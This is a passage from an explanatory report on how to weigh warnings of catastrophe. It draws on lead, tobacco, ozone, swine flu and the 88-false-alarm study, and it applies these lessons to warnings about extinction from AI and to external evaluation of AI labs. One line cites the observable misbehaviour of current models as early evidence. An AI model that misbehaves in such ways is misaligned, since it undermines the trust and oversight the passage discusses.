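Suppose a warner puts the chance of disaster at 50% if nobody acts and 5% if people take precautions. A sceptic puts it at 1% without precautions and 0.1% with them. A listener gives each view an even chance of being right. If nobody acts and no disaster comes, the listener should lower the warner's chance of being right to about 34%, because the warner thought that outcome much less likely than the sceptic did. If people take precautions and no disaster comes, the chance should fall only to about 49%, so the listener learns almost nothing about who was right.

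In some cases there is other evidence of whether the danger was real. After regulators relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA, laboratories spent decades doing the experiments that the 1974 letter had asked them to postpone. That amounts to a test of the danger, so this report counts the warning as not borne out rather than averted. The countries that did little about the year 2000 bug are a rough control group, although they may have avoided trouble because of repairs made elsewhere. Scientists could observe the chemistry of ozone loss over Antarctica, and in 2009 a NASA team calculated that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065 if CFC production had kept growing.

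None of these checks works well for the risk of extinction from AI. Companies could relax their precautions gradually and watch for trouble, as the biologists did, but Hubinger and others fear a failure that would leave no second chance. There is also no other planet without precautions to compare with ours. The nearest equivalent to the chlorine over Antarctica is the misbehaviour of current models, which people can observe and measure without waiting for a catastrophe.

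### When the makers reassured and outsiders were right

Builders have also kept quiet about real dangers, or denied them. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a compound of lead stopped car engines from knocking. He soon had lead poisoning himself. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey, and many others went to hospital. Midgley called a press conference, washed his hands in the liquid and breathed its vapour for a minute to try to show that it was harmless.

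Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial disease at Harvard, and Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. But for the next four decades the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, the medical adviser to the company that sold the lead additive. He maintained that lead was natural in the body and safe below a certain level, and the industry paid for most of the research. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured the age of the Earth, challenged this view after repeatedly finding lead contamination in his samples. He argued in 1965 that people carried far more lead than their ancestors. In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. He later co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. In 2021 Algeria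 became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

The tobacco companies knew more than they admitted. University and hospital researchers in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In January 1954 the companies published a statement in more than 400 American newspapers saying there was no proof that smoking caused it. In 1963 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive, and in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress they believed it was not. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, spoke out in the mid-1990s, long after outside researchers had established the link to cancer.

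Knowing a product well doesn't make people candid about it. For years Kehoe probably knew more about lead than his critics did, and his conclusions still suited his employer. Reassurances from AI companies deserve at least as much suspicion as their warnings receive. This doesn't mean that Jensen Huang or Yann LeCun is hiding anything. Nobody has produced an AI equivalent of the tobacco memos, and the damaging information that leaks from AI companies is often something their staff have already said in public.

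Most people in the lead and tobacco businesses never warned anyone, although the danger was real, so silence among AI staff is poor reassurance.

### The study of 88 false alarms

Opponents of regulation often argue that officials overreact to imaginary dangers. The editors of the European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they could use. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for such cases. They read the critics' books and articles, interviewed experts, and collected 88 alarms that somebody had called false. The method comes from an earlier peer-reviewed article, *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

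A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk was not real.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
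| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Fixing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms concerned a disease of maize, the safety of irradiated food, and swine flu. Experts played a central role in the swine flu case. In early 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked the country's leading specialists for advice, and they voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. One member of an advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it unless the disease spread, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

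About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so the warning could be checked against what happened even though the government had acted on it. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was foolish given the evidence at the time, but they think officials should have been more open about the disagreement, which a unanimous vote hid.

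Four false alarms out of 88 cases is under 5%, but the share depends heavily on what one counts. The 32 undecided cases may include many false alarms. Another 32 cases have a clear answer, 28 real and 4 false, so one in eight of those was a false alarm. The vaccine scare is missing from the four only because no government withdrew the vaccine, although frightened parents stopped having their children vaccinated. Counting all eleven unregulated alarms as false would raise the share to 15 out of 43, or about a third. That would be too high, because one of the eleven is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

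The list has two opposite biases. It came largely from authors who wanted to show that regulators overreact, so it should contain more false alarms than an ordinary sample. But Hansen and Tickner, who judged the borderline cases, favour precaution. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

They also suggest why so many real dangers ended up on lists of false alarms. Some companies recruited scientists and media experts to deny any risk from their products, whether or not it was real. This fits the history of lead and tobacco. It is also a reason to be careful with the word "panic", since lists of past panics that come from an industry's friends tend to include real dangers.

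Most of the 88 cases concern products or substances that people were already using, so researchers could eventually compare people who had been exposed with people who had not. None resembles a warning about a machine that nobody has built. Hansen and Tickner think false alarms usually do little harm because alternatives exist. People who gave up saccharin, for example, could use other sweeteners. The harm from a false alarm about AI would depend on the remedy. Letting in outside evaluators would do little harm if the danger proved imaginary, whereas halting frontier development could delay useful medicines as well as profits.

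By contrast, the European Environment Agency says that only five of the 34 case studies in its collection describe precautionary action, and that most of the others are about warnings people ignored at great cost. A reader who knew only these cases would believe far more alarms than one who knew only the moral panics.

### How to judge a lone warner

Richard Clarke, who ran counter-terrorism at the White House, had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R. P. Eddy, a former diplomat, looked for a way to recognise accurate warners in time. They call such people Cassandras, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. They studied people who had been right and ignored, including those who warned about Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear plant and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. They then applied what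 they had learned to people whose warnings were still unresolved, including Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI and the climate scientist James Hansen.

Their method, the Cassandra Coefficient, assesses the warner, the audience that has to decide, the issue itself and the critics, as Clarke explained to Big Think. It covers 24 factors, each of which the user scores as high, medium, low or absent, according to IBM's summary. Clarke and Eddy ask, for example, whether the warner is a proven expert who reasons from data, and whether anything like the predicted disaster has happened before, because people find it hard to believe in one without precedent. They also ask whether the decision-maker would have to admit a mistake or can't follow the technical argument, and whether the critics have a personal or professional stake in the warning being wrong.

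Clarke and Eddy's approach corrects a real error, since many people ignore a warning because the person giving it is strange or annoying. Its basic weakness is that they built it from cases in which the warner was right. Someone who gives a false warning may also be an expert whom decision-makers find hard to follow. Without a comparable set of wrong warnings, nobody can tell which of the 24 factors distinguish true warnings from false ones. For example, people may have ignored a true warning because the event had no precedent, but every imagined catastrophe also lacks a precedent.

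Bayesian Investor (2018), a blogger who reviewed Clarke and Eddy's book, tried its method on Madoff, one of the book's own examples. He concluded that it would have led him to give the warnings about the fraud fairly low priority, because Madoff did not look much like a typical con man. He suspected that Clarke and Eddy would have scored some factors differently. If careful users can disagree about a case whose outcome they already know, they will surely disagree about AI.

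Asked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology how to tell real warnings from scaremongering, Clarke said that people with a real one give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong, according to MIT News. Molina and Rowland did this, and other chemists spent ten years checking their work. Parnas published his reasoning in a scientific magazine, where his opponents could answer it. The scientists who warned about mirror life released their technical report and said they welcomed arguments they had not considered. Harris's claim about the liver would not have held up under the same kind of checking.

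AI insiders find this test harder to meet, often through no fault of their own. Rowland could describe his chlorine reactions to any chemist, who could then repeat the work. A researcher who leaves Anthropic or OpenAI can't take the unreleased models or test records along, so only someone with access like METR's could look at the same data and try to prove the researcher wrong.
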